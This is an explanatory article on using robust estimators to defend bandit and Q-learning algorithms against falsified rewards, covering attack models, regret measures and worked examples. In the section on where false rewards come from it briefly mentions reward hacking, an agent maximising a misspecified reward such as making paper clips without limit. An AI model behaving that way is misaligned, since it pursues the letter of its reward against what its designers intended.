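# Robust estimators as a defence against reward manipulation in bandits and reinforcement learning

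## Learning from rewards, and why a false reward misleads an average

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Its simplest case is the bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options. In both settings the learner uses past rewards to estimate how good each action is, so anyone who can falsify some of those rewards can influence what it learns. The most studied defence for a single agent replaces the average inside the algorithm, or the update built on that average, with an estimator from robust statistics, such as the median or the trimmed mean. The error of such an estimator stays bounded as long as the share of false data stays within a certain limit. A bounded error does not guarantee good behaviour, so it also matters which manipulations each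 algorithm stops.

### Bandits, regret and the UCB rule

The name "bandit" comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets up the problem with K arms and T rounds. In each round the learner pulls one arm and collects a reward. Each arm's rewards follow a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. For instance, a news website picks a headline for each visitor and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It sees only the reward of the headline it showed. The learner therefore has to divide its rounds between exploring, which means trying arms to learn about their rewards, and exploiting, which means pulling the arm that looks best so far.

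Regret measures the expected reward a learner loses by pulling arms other than the best one. If μ* is the true mean reward of the best arm and μₐ is that of arm a, each pull of arm a adds the gap Δₐ = μ* − μₐ to the regret. A learner that keeps making the same mistake has regret proportional to the number of rounds T, while a good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round goes to zero. When some rewards are false, the definition of regret must specify which rewards count. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) argues for counting only the true ones, because a measure that compares true rewards with observed ones can turn negative, and means little if the attacker can inflate the observed rewards without limit.

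The obvious estimate of an arm's value is its empirical mean, the sum of its rewards divided by the number of pulls. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a small example of why it is not enough to pull whichever arm has the highest mean. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is higher by 1/4. The learner tries each arm once and from then on pulls the one with the higher empirical mean. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its only trial and the learner never returns to it. The learner then loses 1/4 in expected reward in every remaining round, even though no reward was manipulated.

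The UCB rule (upper confidence bound) repairs this by adding a margin for uncertainty. In each round the learner pulls the arm with the highest index:

index of arm a = empirical mean of a + √( 2 log(2T²K/δ) / nₐ )

Here nₐ is the number of times the learner has pulled arm a, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values strays from its true mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, no arm's true mean ever exceeds its index. An arm can have the highest index because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely pulled it, and four times as many pulls halve the margin. Foster and Rakhlin prove that the regret of this rule is at most of order √(KT log(KT/δ)). For fixed gaps, it is at most of order log(KT/δ)/Δₐ, summed over the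 inferior arms, which is only logarithmic in T. Regret grows this slowly because the learner soon stops pulling arms that look bad, but an attacker can exploit the same behaviour.

### One false reward in an average

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the rewards really come from the arm. If someone changes one of n rewards by an amount b, the mean moves by b/n. Take an arm whose twenty rewards add up to 12, so that its mean is 0.6, and lower one of them by 10:

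(12 − 10) / 20 = 0.1

The shift in the mean is proportional to b and unbounded, so an attacker can move the mean to any value with one false reward of the right size.

If the number of false rewards is fixed, the shift they cause in the empirical mean fades as n grows and more honest rewards arrive. The shift persists when false rewards make up a fixed share ε of everything the learner observes. In that case, if the affected rewards are changed by b on average, the empirical mean converges to μ + εb.

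A learner that knows its rewards lie between 0 and 1 can discard values outside that range, which limits the effect of each false reward on an average of n rewards to 1/n. But false rewards within the range can still mislead it. Suppose an attacker replaces one reward in ten at random, using 0 for the better of two arms and 1 for the worse. The learner keeps these false rewards because both values are valid. If the true gap between the arms' means is Δ, the observed gap is 0.9Δ − 0.1, so the worse arm appears better whenever Δ is below 1/9.

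### Estimates decide which data come next

A false reward can do more harm to a bandit learner than a false value does in a fixed dataset, because the learner uses its estimates to decide what to observe next. A wrong estimate can stop it from collecting the data that would correct the error. In the two-arm example above, the greedy learner abandons the better arm with probability 1/4. An attacker can raise that probability to 1 by setting the arm's first reward to 0, which takes at most one false reward. The regret is then about T/4, however long the run lasts.

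UCB is more patient, but the same mechanism is at work. When the learner stops pulling an arm, neither its mean nor its number of pulls changes. The formula above contains the total number of rounds T and not the current round, so the index of the neglected arm stays exactly where it was. Meanwhile the index of its rival sinks towards the rival's true mean and, barring the failure probability δ, never below it. If a false reward pushes the index of the best arm under the true mean of the second-best, the learner does not come back. For a single false reward this requires b/n to exceed roughly the margin plus the gap. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, an arm with 20 pulls has a margin of about 1.56, and if the gap is 0.2, lowering one reward by 36 is enough. (Versions of UCB that put the current round inside the logarithm do return to the arm, at longer and longer intervals.)

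If a learner rejects impossible values, an attacker must use a series of plausible false rewards instead of a single absurd one, but the series can be short. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, explain this for active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB. The algorithm pulls all arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its mean trails another's by more than the sum of their confidence margins. An attacker can make it drop the best arm by falsifying rewards in the first O(log T) of T rounds. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, start from the same weakness.

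An attacker does more lasting damage by lowering a good arm's rewards than by raising a bad arm's. Suppose one of a bad arm's first 20 rewards is too high by 10, which raises its mean by 0.5. The learner then pulls that arm more often and collects its true rewards, so after 1,000 pulls the false reward adds only 0.01 to the mean. If one of the best arm's first 20 rewards is instead too low by 10, the learner stops pulling that arm, and its mean stays 0.5 too low because no new rewards dilute the error. To keep a bad arm looking good, an attacker has to keep falsifying its rewards, whereas an attacker who makes the best arm look bad has to do so only while the learner still pulls it. Designers of a defence should therefore consider early damage to the best arm first.

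### States, Q-values and policy gradients

In a bandit problem, the agent's choice affects only the reward. A Markov decision process adds states, and a bandit is the special case with a single state. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward with mean R(s, a) and moves to a state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

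The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties each Q-value to those of the states that follow:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

An agent that knows these values only has to pick the action with the largest one. Q-learning estimates them from experience. After each step, in the form used by Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, the agent replaces its old estimate with a mixture:

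Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. The formula updates an average one reward at a time. With γ = 0 and a step size of 1/n at the n-th visit, it gives exactly the empirical mean of the rewards. With a constant α, it gives a weighted average in which the newest reward has weight α and older rewards count for less and less. A reward that is false by b immediately moves the estimate by αb, so the shift is again proportional to b.

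Unlike a bandit's update, the bracket includes an estimate of the next state's value, which the algorithm treats as data. This is called bootstrapping, and it carries errors from one state to another. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) works through a corridor of three states with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1, where leaving the last state at the far end gives a reward of 1. After the first episode the agent values that final move at 1. After the second it values the move before it at 0.9, and after the third it values the move before that at 0.81. Q-learning is supposed to spread values this way, but a false reward of 1 would spread in the same way, leaving the agent with wrong values for two states where nobody had tampered with a reward.

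Maity and Mitra show that Q-learning does not recover with more data if the attacker keeps falsifying a fixed share of the rewards. The algorithm still converges, but to the Q-values of a different decision problem, one with the falsified mean rewards. In their example, one action in a certain state pays d and the other −d. Suppose d is 1 and the attacker replaces the reward with probability 1%, using −200 for the good action and +200 for the bad one. The good action's mean becomes 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 and the bad one's +1.01, so the learner ends up preferring the wrong action. The attacker can make the error arbitrarily large by using larger false rewards. In this setting the learner receives a fresh sample for every state and action in every iteration, so the error comes from averaging alone and not from the shortage of samples of the good arm that ruins a bandit learner.

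In practice an agent usually gathers its own experience, mostly taking the action with the highest current Q-value and occasionally a random one. This brings back the bandit's feedback loop in a worse form, because an agent that avoids an action also stops visiting the states it leads to. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that a fixed policy collects the data. Even then, rarely visited state-action pairs are a weak point. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) points out that in earlier guarantees the error due to false rewards grows as the least-visited pair is visited less often, and presents an algorithm that removes this dependence. The effect may therefore come partly from the older algorithms and proofs rather than from the problem itself.

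Policy gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. REINFORCE, the basic method, runs one episode, computes the discounted sum of rewards Gₖ from each step k onward, and changes θ by η γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ), where η is a small step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes action aₖ more probable in state sₖ, so actions followed by high returns become more frequent. Each change is one noisy sample of an expected value, and the averaging happens over many small steps. A reward at step l that is false by b changes Gₖ by γˡ⁻ᵏ b for every step k up to l, so one false reward strengthens or weakens the whole chain of actions that led to it. Many variants subtract a baseline from the return to reduce noise, but they commonly learn it from the same rewards.

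### Where false rewards come from

Robust estimators are meant to defend against an outsider who alters the reward on its way to the learner. Reward hacking is a different problem. As Murphy describes it, the agent maximises the reward its designer wrote down, but the result is not what the designer wanted. The stock example is an agent rewarded for every paper clip it makes, with no other constraint. Every reward it receives is genuine, so there is no false reward for a robust estimator to reject. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists rewards among the main targets of attack, along with the environment, observations, actions and policies.

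Click fraud is the standard example. Lykouris and colleagues describe a bot that repeatedly searches for a certain ad and never clicks on it, so that the ad seems unpopular and a competitor's ad replaces it. In bandit terms, the bot lowers the observed reward of a good arm. Lykouris and colleagues also mention fake restaurant reviews by competitors, and a restaurant that disappoints for a while because of construction next door, which corrupts the data without malice. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, add fake users of recommendation systems, vehicle sensors under an attacker's control, and biased or malicious human feedback. Such feedback is a concern wherever developers train language models on people's ratings. Niss and Tewari list malware that clicks on ads, people who click at random to hide their interests, and activity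 monitors that may mistake vigorous arm movements for running.

These are mostly motivating examples and don't show how common false rewards are, but rough figures exist for human raters. Niss and Tewari cite studies in which 2–30% of workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, gave low-quality answers even after screening for fraud. In survey research, estimates of careless responses range from 1% to 30%, most often around 8–12%, and these responses are generally not a random sample. Niss and Tewari have in mind applications in education, where there may be very few rewards to learn from. In one experiment they describe, a bandit algorithm chose among student-written explanations of maths problems using ratings from 1 to 10 by 150 people. If one explanation has ten ratings and a bored participant enters 1 instead of an honest 9, its average drops by 0.8.

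## Stating what the attacker can do

Every guarantee for a robust algorithm depends on an attack model, which specifies what the attacker knows and can change. Five choices define the model: whether the limit on corruption applies to the number of false rewards or to their total size, whether a single false reward can be arbitrarily large, whether the attacker sees the learner's action first, who picks the corrupted rounds, and whether the limit holds for each arm separately. A guarantee under one attack model does not carry over to a stronger attacker, so an algorithm that tolerates false rewards from a bored rater may fail against a rival's bot.

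### How many false rewards, or how much change in total

The standard way to limit the number of false rewards comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 described contaminated data as a mixture of two distributions:

(1 − ε)P + εH

Here P is the distribution of an arm's honest rewards, and H can be any distribution. Independently at each pull, the learner sees an honest reward with probability 1 − ε and a draw from H with probability ε. The contamination fraction ε must be below 1/2, since otherwise nothing distinguishes the honest rewards from the false ones.

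Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, study the mildest version, in which the coin doesn't depend on the learner's choices or past rewards, and each arm has its own fixed H. Their example is a beekeeper who compares treatments against varroa mites by counting dead mites by hand. A count can be very wrong, but nobody is trying to mislead the beekeeper. Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, let H change from round to round.

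If an attacker can falsify a fixed share ε of the rewards, no estimator can completely remove the resulting error, even with unlimited data. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, show this with an arm whose honest rewards are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If ε is 0.1, the attacker can place the false rewards just outside this range, so that the observed rewards are spread evenly between −1.11 and 1.11. An arm with honest rewards between −0.89 and 1.11 could produce the same observations, and so could one shifted equally far the other way. The learner therefore cannot locate the median of the honest rewards more precisely than ±0.11. Under an ε limit, an algorithm can be sure of finding the best arm only if the gaps between arms are wide enough.

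The alternative is an attack budget C, which limits the total size of all changes to the rewards. One attack can be larger than another when measured by C but smaller under an ε limit. Changing one reward by 1,000 uses 1,000 units of C but counts as a single false reward under an ε limit. Changing 1,000 rewards by 0.01 each uses only 10 units of C but counts as 1,000 false rewards.

For rewards between 0 and 1, a share ε of false rewards over T rounds corresponds to a budget C of at most εT. This conversion gives a weak guarantee, because theorems for the budget model typically add a term proportional to C to the regret. Gupta and colleagues analyse the case where each round is corrupted with a fixed probability η. Their bound contains the term ηT, so the bound on average regret per round no longer goes to zero. Budget guarantees are most useful when C grows more slowly than T.

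### How large a false reward can be

If honest rewards have a known range, a designer can treat false rewards as bounded with almost no loss. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, assume that no reward changes by more than 1, and point out that a learner can enforce a similar limit by clipping observed rewards to the possible range. Clipping changes their regret bound only by constant factors.

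A wide range protects the mean much less. Altschuler and colleagues imagine a survey of academic salaries, which might lie anywhere between zero and a million dollars. If a tenth of the answers are false, the mean can be off by roughly $100,000, which may be more than the differences the survey is meant to find. Most salaries are far from those extremes, so the median moves much less. For data like these, it makes more sense to assume the false values are unbounded and use an estimator that can handle them.

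The guarantees also depend on how extreme the honest rewards can be. Niss and Tewari require honest rewards to be sub-Gaussian (thin-tailed), with an upper bound on their variance. Basu and colleagues require only a finite variance. They cite mite counts with a mean of about 100 and a reported standard deviation above 200, where a simple Poisson model predicts 10. When counts vary this much, it is hard to tell a miscount from a genuinely bad week.

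### What the attacker sees before acting

A medium adversary chooses each round's false rewards before it knows the learner's action. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner first chooses a probability for each arm. The attacker sees these probabilities, the honest rewards of all arms in that round and everything that happened earlier, and then decides what reward each arm would show if pulled. The learner then draws an arm. A strong adversary sees the drawn arm, and usually its honest reward, before deciding what the learner observes.

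Researchers also measure the budget differently in the two cases. If rₜ(a) is the honest reward of arm a in round t, xₜ(a) the reward it would show, and aₜ the arm the learner pulls, the two budgets are:

- strong adversary: C = Σₜ | xₜ(aₜ) − rₜ(aₜ) |
- medium adversary: C′ = Σₜ maxₐ | xₜ(a) − rₜ(a) |

C counts changes to the pulled arm only, while C′ counts the largest change to any arm, even if the learner pulls a different one. C is therefore never larger than C′. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that the two models differ substantially, because only the changes the learner sees count against a strong adversary.

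Some algorithms choose arms at random and divide each observed reward by the probability of drawing that arm, which keeps their estimates correct on average. If the probability is 1%, a reward of 1 counts as 100. Di and Gu explain how a strong adversary exploits this by waiting until the learner draws a rare arm before corrupting the reward. Each unit of C then shifts the running total for a 1% arm by 100. A medium adversary has to choose its corruption before the draw, and the learner draws another arm in 99 rounds out of 100, so each unit of C′ shifts the total by only 1 on average.

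A medium adversary is as dangerous as a strong one when the learner does not randomise. UCB, for example, computes its next arm from past data, so an attacker who knows the data and the rule can predict the choice. Several robust algorithms for the medium adversary depend on random pulls for this reason. Wang and colleagues prove that strong adversaries can do more damage than medium ones with the same budget.

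The names vary between authors, which makes theorems easy to misread. Di and Gu call the medium adversary "weak", as do Liu, Tajdini and colleagues (2024) in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*. Wang and colleagues instead reserve "weak" for an attacker who does not react to the learner. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, calls the medium adversary "oblivious" and the strong one "targeted", but Altschuler and colleagues use "oblivious" for a much less capable attacker.

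### Who picks the corrupted rounds

In Huber's mixture, chance determines which rewards are false. Altschuler and colleagues describe three attackers subject to this constraint. They write the observed reward as (1 − D)Y + DZ, where Y is the honest reward, Z is the false one, and D is 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise.

- The **oblivious** adversary chooses the distributions of the false rewards in advance, so Z does not depend on the honest rewards or on the coin flips.
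- The **prescient** adversary knows all honest rewards and all coin flips, past and future, and can choose every Z accordingly. The coin still falls independently of Y.
- The **malicious** adversary can also link the coin to the honest reward, as long as D is still 1 with probability ε overall.

Suppose an arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and ε is 0.1. If a prescient adversary replaces rewards with 0, 40% of the replacements change nothing because the reward was already 0, and the mean falls to 0.54. A malicious adversary replaces only 1s, one in six of them, and the mean falls to 0.5. Altschuler and colleagues look for the arm with the highest median. They find that this is no harder with a prescient adversary than with an oblivious one, and harder by at most a factor of about two with a malicious one. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification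 in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, keep the oblivious adversary but look for the arm with the highest mean, which is the usual goal.

Even the malicious adversary cannot concentrate its false rewards at the start. The coin flips for an arm are independent across rounds, so with ε = 0.05 an arm's first 20 rewards include one false reward on average. All three models largely rule out early damage to the best arm, which is the attack that bandit learners handle worst.

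The strong-contamination model, which Maity and Mitra used in their 2024 work on Q-learning, lets the attacker choose which rounds to corrupt. Their attacker knows the whole decision problem and everything the learner observes, and can change the rewards of all state-action pairs in an iteration by any amount. The only limit is that, for every t, at most a share ε of the first t iterations may be corrupted. In Huber's model, chance decides which rounds are corrupted, so the attacker can't choose them, and the limit on the share holds only on average.

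Maity and Mitra's 2026 algorithm learns from a single stream of experience, which is harder than receiving a fresh sample for every state-action pair. For this setting they returned to Huber's model, in which chance rather than the attacker determines which rewards are corrupted. The false rewards can still be unbounded and depend on the history. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* also uses Huber's model and extends it to false observations of the state. The newer guarantees therefore cover more realistic data but assume an attacker with less control over timing.

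### A cap on each arm or on the whole run

Niss and Tewari let the attacker see all honest rewards in advance, watch each action and replace rewards with any value. In return they impose a strict cap. If Nₐ(t) is the number of times the learner has pulled arm a by round t, and rₐ(i) and xₐ(i) are the honest and observed rewards of its i-th pull, then

Σᵢ 1{ rₐ(i) ≠ xₐ(i) } ≤ ε · Nₐ(t)  for every arm a and every round t,

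where the sum runs over the arm's first Nₐ(t) pulls and counts the false rewards among them. With ε = 0.1, the first nine rewards of every arm must be honest. This excludes the attack that ruins a greedy learner by falsifying the best arm's first reward.

A cap on the whole run offers no such protection. Over 10,000 rounds, ε = 0.01 allows 100 false rewards, and the attacker can use all of them on the first 100 pulls of the best arm. Gupta and colleagues mention a stricter version by Kapoor, Patel and Kar, in which at most a share ε of the rounds so far may be corrupted at any moment. Rarely pulled arms are still vulnerable under this version. After 1,000 rounds it allows ten false rewards, and if the learner has pulled the best arm only 15 times, spread evenly over those rounds, all ten can fall on that arm. Two thirds of its data would then be false, more than any robust estimator can withstand.

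This problem does not arise in Maity and Mitra's 2024 setting because every state-action pair receives a reward in every iteration, so a cap on corrupted iterations also caps the corrupted rewards for each pair. Ordinary bandits and agents that gather their own experience lack this safeguard.

Random errors can exceed a per-arm cap even without an attacker. If each reward is false with probability 0.1, the chance of two or more false rewards among an arm's first ten is about 26%, while a cap of ε = 0.1 allows only one. Niss and Tewari include such violations in their simulations. A designer who relies on the theorem should choose an ε well above the expected error rate, or collect enough rewards per arm before trusting the estimates.

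### Why regret should count true rewards

Suppose the attacker changes what the learner observes but not what its actions are really worth. Niss and Tewari compare two ways of measuring regret in that case:

- true-reward regret = maxₐ E[ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ) ]
- mixed regret = maxₐ E[ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ xₜ(aₜ) ]

Mixed regret is the best arm's true rewards minus the rewards the learner observes. Suppose two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.4, and a learner pulls the worse one 1,000 times. Its true-reward regret is 200. If the attacker replaces ten of the observed rewards with 100, the observed total is about 1,396, and the mixed regret is 600 − 1,396 = −796. By this measure the learner has beaten the best arm, although it made the wrong choice every time. Niss and Tewari add that it is unclear what mixed regret even an optimal strategy should have, so there is no benchmark for judging a result.

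Counting observed rewards on both sides of the comparison avoids this inconsistency but can hide a failure. Gupta and colleagues describe one arm that always pays 0, another that always pays 1, and an attacker who swaps their rewards in each round with probability 1/2. The learner then sees each arm pay 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it can't tell which is better. If it picks between them at random, it loses about T/2 in true rewards over T rounds, but its expected loss in observed rewards is zero relative to either arm.

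Observed rewards are the right measure when the corruption changes the outcome itself. In Ito's example, a learner follows expert predictions and suffers the consequences if someone corrupts them. Ito also shows that expected regret in observed rewards and expected regret in true rewards differ by at most 2C in the medium-adversary model, so the choice of measure hardly matters when the budget C is small. Readers still need to check which measure a theorem uses. Lykouris and colleagues count the corrupted rewards as what the learner actually receives, whereas Gupta and colleagues, who otherwise use nearly the same model, count true mean rewards in their main result.

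### An advertising bandit with fake clicks

Suppose a platform shows one of several ads on each of 100,000 page views and receives a reward of 1 for a click. A competitor wants the platform to drop ad A, which genuine visitors click 5% of the time. The platform's fraud team estimates that bots account for 2% of views.

The estimate allows up to 2,000 fake views, but a fake view uses the budget only if it changes the reward. Bots that never click on ad A, which has a 5% click rate, change the reward only where a genuine visitor would have clicked, which is about 100 times in 2,000 views. Bots that always click on a poor ad with the same click rate would change about 1,900 rewards. Withholding clicks from a good ad therefore uses very little of the budget.

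When rewards are ad clicks, the attacker's changes are bounded because every reward is 0 or 1. Fake clicks therefore don't look unusual, and clipping has no effect. The median doesn't help either, because it is 0 for every ad that fewer than half of visitors click.

A bot that runs its own searches has to start each one before it knows which ad will appear. Its operator can set the rule "never click on ad A" in advance, so the bot fits the medium adversary, and C′ counts the change to ad A's reward whichever ad appears. Malware on genuine visitors' devices can wait until ad A appears and then suppress the click, so the platform needs to assume a strong adversary unless it can rule out such malware.

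Corruption can affect random rounds or rounds the attacker chooses. Accidental taps on a phone screen are spread over the whole run, and independent coin flips, one per round, model them well. The competitor will prefer the first hours of a new ad, when each missing click has the greatest effect on the ad's average.

The 2% limit applies to all traffic combined, not to each ad separately. If ad A has had only 500 views so far, all of them could be fake without breaking the overall limit. The platform could use Niss and Tewari's guarantee only if it checked each ad's traffic separately and kept the share of false rewards below ε from the start.

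The platform thus faces a strong adversary who chooses which rounds to corrupt and has a total corruption budget, and the rewards are bounded. The platform's regret should count clicks by genuine visitors. Gupta and colleagues also define a version of regret that leaves out the corrupted rounds, which suits fake page views because no genuine visitor was there to click.

The table lists the main models roughly from weakest to strongest, starting with random errors. The order is only approximate because ε limits and budgets restrict different things.

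| Model | Limit on false rewards | What the attacker controls | Applications it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted by Nature (Basu and colleagues) | Probability ε per reward, any size | Nothing; errors ignore the learner and the past | Counting mistakes, faulty sensors |
| Oblivious (Altschuler and colleagues; Mukherjee and colleagues) | Probability ε per reward, any size | Distributions of false values, chosen in advance | Surveys, drug tests, software trials with unfixed bugs |
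| Prescient (Altschuler and colleagues) | Probability ε per reward, any size | False values, with knowledge of all data | Existing records that an intruder reads before the learner does |
| Malicious (Altschuler and colleagues) | Probability ε per reward, any size | False values, and which honest values to replace more often | Hackers who try harder to alter certain results |
| Strong contamination (Maity and Mitra) | At most a share ε of iterations so far, any size | False values and timing | Q-learning from a simulator whose reward output an attacker can reach |
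| Per-arm cap (Niss and Tewari) | At most a share ε of each arm's rewards at every moment, any size | False values and timing, after seeing the action | Ratings with a separate quality check for each item |
| Budget, medium adversary (Lykouris and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues) | Total C′, bounded rewards | False values and timing, before the action is drawn | Bots that run their own searches, fake reviews |
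| Budget, strong adversary (Wang and colleagues; Di and Gu) | Total C, bounded or clipped rewards | False values and timing, after seeing the action and its reward | Malware on users' devices, an intruder in the reward channel |

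## Choosing a robust estimate of the mean

An estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of false rewards at which its error stays bounded. It must be at least as large as the share of an arm's rewards that may be false under the attack model. The empirical mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single false reward can move it by any amount, and no estimator has a breakdown point above one half. A bounded error can still be large enough to rank the wrong arm first, so a designer cannot choose an estimator by its breakdown point alone.

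### Ten rewards, two of them false

Suppose an arm has a true mean of 1.0, and its eight uncorrupted rewards so far are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which also average 1.0. If an attacker adds two false rewards of −50, the mean of all ten falls to −9.2.

The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the number of rewards is even. Here the fifth and sixth values are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. The α-trimmed mean sorts the rewards, removes a fraction α from each end, and averages the rest. With α = 0.2, it removes both false rewards along with 1.2 and 1.3, and the remaining six average 0.917.

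Suppose the attacker uses 0.6 twice instead of −50. The mean rises to 0.92, but the median and the trimmed mean stay the same, as they would for any two false rewards below 0.7, because the false rewards still occupy the two lowest places. Both estimates remain biased because the false rewards push every honest reward two places up the ranking, which leaves lower values in the middle of the list. If a rival arm has a true mean of 0.96 and the learner estimates it correctly, both estimators rank the rival first, even though the false rewards look ordinary.

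### Cutting off the extremes

The median has a breakdown point of 1/2 and no parameter to set. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) shows that if at most a share s of the rewards is false, the median stays between the (1/2 − s) and (1/2 + s) quantiles of the honest distribution, up to sampling error. With s = 0.1, those are the 40th and 60th percentiles.

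The damage an attacker can do depends on how closely the honest rewards cluster around the median, so Guan and colleagues require a minimum density of honest rewards there. An arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise violates this condition, and an attacker who replaces a tenth of its rewards with 0 moves the median from 1 to 0. The median also needs a reasonable number of rewards, because after a single pull it equals that one reward, even if the attacker has corrupted it.

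The trimmed mean has a breakdown point of α, because an attacker can put all the false rewards at the same end. The designer therefore needs α to be at least ε, but ε is rarely known exactly. At α = 0 the estimator is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 1/2 it approaches the median. For values in between, it averages more of the honest rewards than the median does, which usually makes it less noisy.

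The α-shorth mean can make all its cuts at one end. It finds the shortest interval that contains a share 1 − α of the rewards and averages the rewards inside it. To find this interval, a program sorts the n rewards, slides a window of (1 − α)n rewards along the list, and keeps the window with the smallest difference between its largest and smallest values. With the two rewards of −50 and α = 0.2, that window contains the eight honest rewards and the estimate is exactly 1.0. Niss and Tewari suggest that the shorth mean may beat the trimmed mean when false rewards are skewed to one side but not extreme.

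That advice does not hold against an attacker who knows the estimator. With two false rewards of 0.6, the eight lowest rewards span only 0.5, while the eight honest ones span 0.6, so the window keeps both false rewards and drops the honest rewards of 1.2 and 1.3. The estimate falls to 0.84, which is further from the honest mean than the ordinary mean is. The shorth mean works best when the false rewards are far from the honest ones, and worst when they are just outside the honest range.

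### Averaging in blocks

The median of means divides n rewards into k blocks of N = n/k each, averages every block, and takes the median of the k averages. Suppose the ten rewards arrive in the order 1.0, −50, 0.8, 1.2, −50, 1.1, 0.7, 1.3, 0.9, 1.0. Blocks of two average −24.5, 1.0, −24.45, 1.0 and 0.95, and the median of these is 0.95.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof of why median-of-means works when the rewards have not been manipulated. If n rewards are divided into k blocks of N rewards each, each block average lies within 2σ/√N of the true mean with probability at least 3/4, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The median can miss by more only if at least half the block averages do, which has probability at most e^(−k/8). With k = 8 log(1/δ) blocks, rounded up, the error is therefore at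 most σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

One false reward can ruin a whole block, so with N rewards per block the breakdown point is about 1/(2N). For δ = 0.01 the formula gives 37 blocks, however many rewards there are. The median withstands 18 ruined blocks, and therefore any 18 false rewards, which is 1.8% of 1,000 rewards but 0.18% of 10,000. This percentage falls as data accumulates unless the designer also increases the number of blocks.

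### Limiting the influence of each reward

Huber's estimator keeps every reward but caps its influence. It is the value θ that solves

Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0, where ψ(x) = x if |x| ≤ β, β if x > β, and −β if x < −β

With the cap, a false reward of −50 counts only as much as a reward that lies β below the estimate. If β is very large, the cap has no effect and the solution is the ordinary mean, while a very small β gives approximately the median.

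The theorem of Basu and colleagues requires β to be above 4σ. The honest rewards in the example have σ = 0.19, so β = 0.75 is large enough. Each false reward then contributes −0.75 to the sum, and the estimate is (8 − 2 × 0.75)/8 = 0.81. With β = 0.19, the estimate would be 0.92. In their experiments, Basu and colleagues set β between 0.1σ and 1.5σ because these values seemed to work better than the theory suggests.

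For a fixed β the breakdown point is 1/2, though the theorem covers only ε below 1/5. The protection disappears if the designer sets σ to the standard deviation of the corrupted data. For all ten rewards, the standard deviation is 20.4. Four times that is 82, so nothing reaches the cap, and Huber's estimate is −9.2, the same as the mean. Basu and colleagues recommend a robust measure of spread such as the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the rewards from their median. Here it is 0.2.

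Catoni's estimator has the same structure, but its influence function grows slowly instead of stopping at a cap. It is the value y that solves

Σᵢ ψ(a(xᵢ − y)) = 0, where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0

The scale a is √(2 log(1/δ)/(nσ²)), up to a small correction. On honest data with known variance, the error is at most √(2σ² log(1/δ)/(n − 2 log(1/δ))) with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Lugosi and Mendelson note that the constant √2 is the best possible.

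A logarithm grows slowly but has no limit, so a large enough false reward can still move the estimate arbitrarily far, and the breakdown point of this version is zero. For the ten rewards, with δ = 0.05 and the honest σ, Catoni's estimate is −0.26 if the false rewards are −50 and about −3.9 if they are −5,000. Catoni's conditions also allow bounded influence functions, which raise the breakdown point, but the scale a still shrinks as n grows, which causes a separate problem under corruption.

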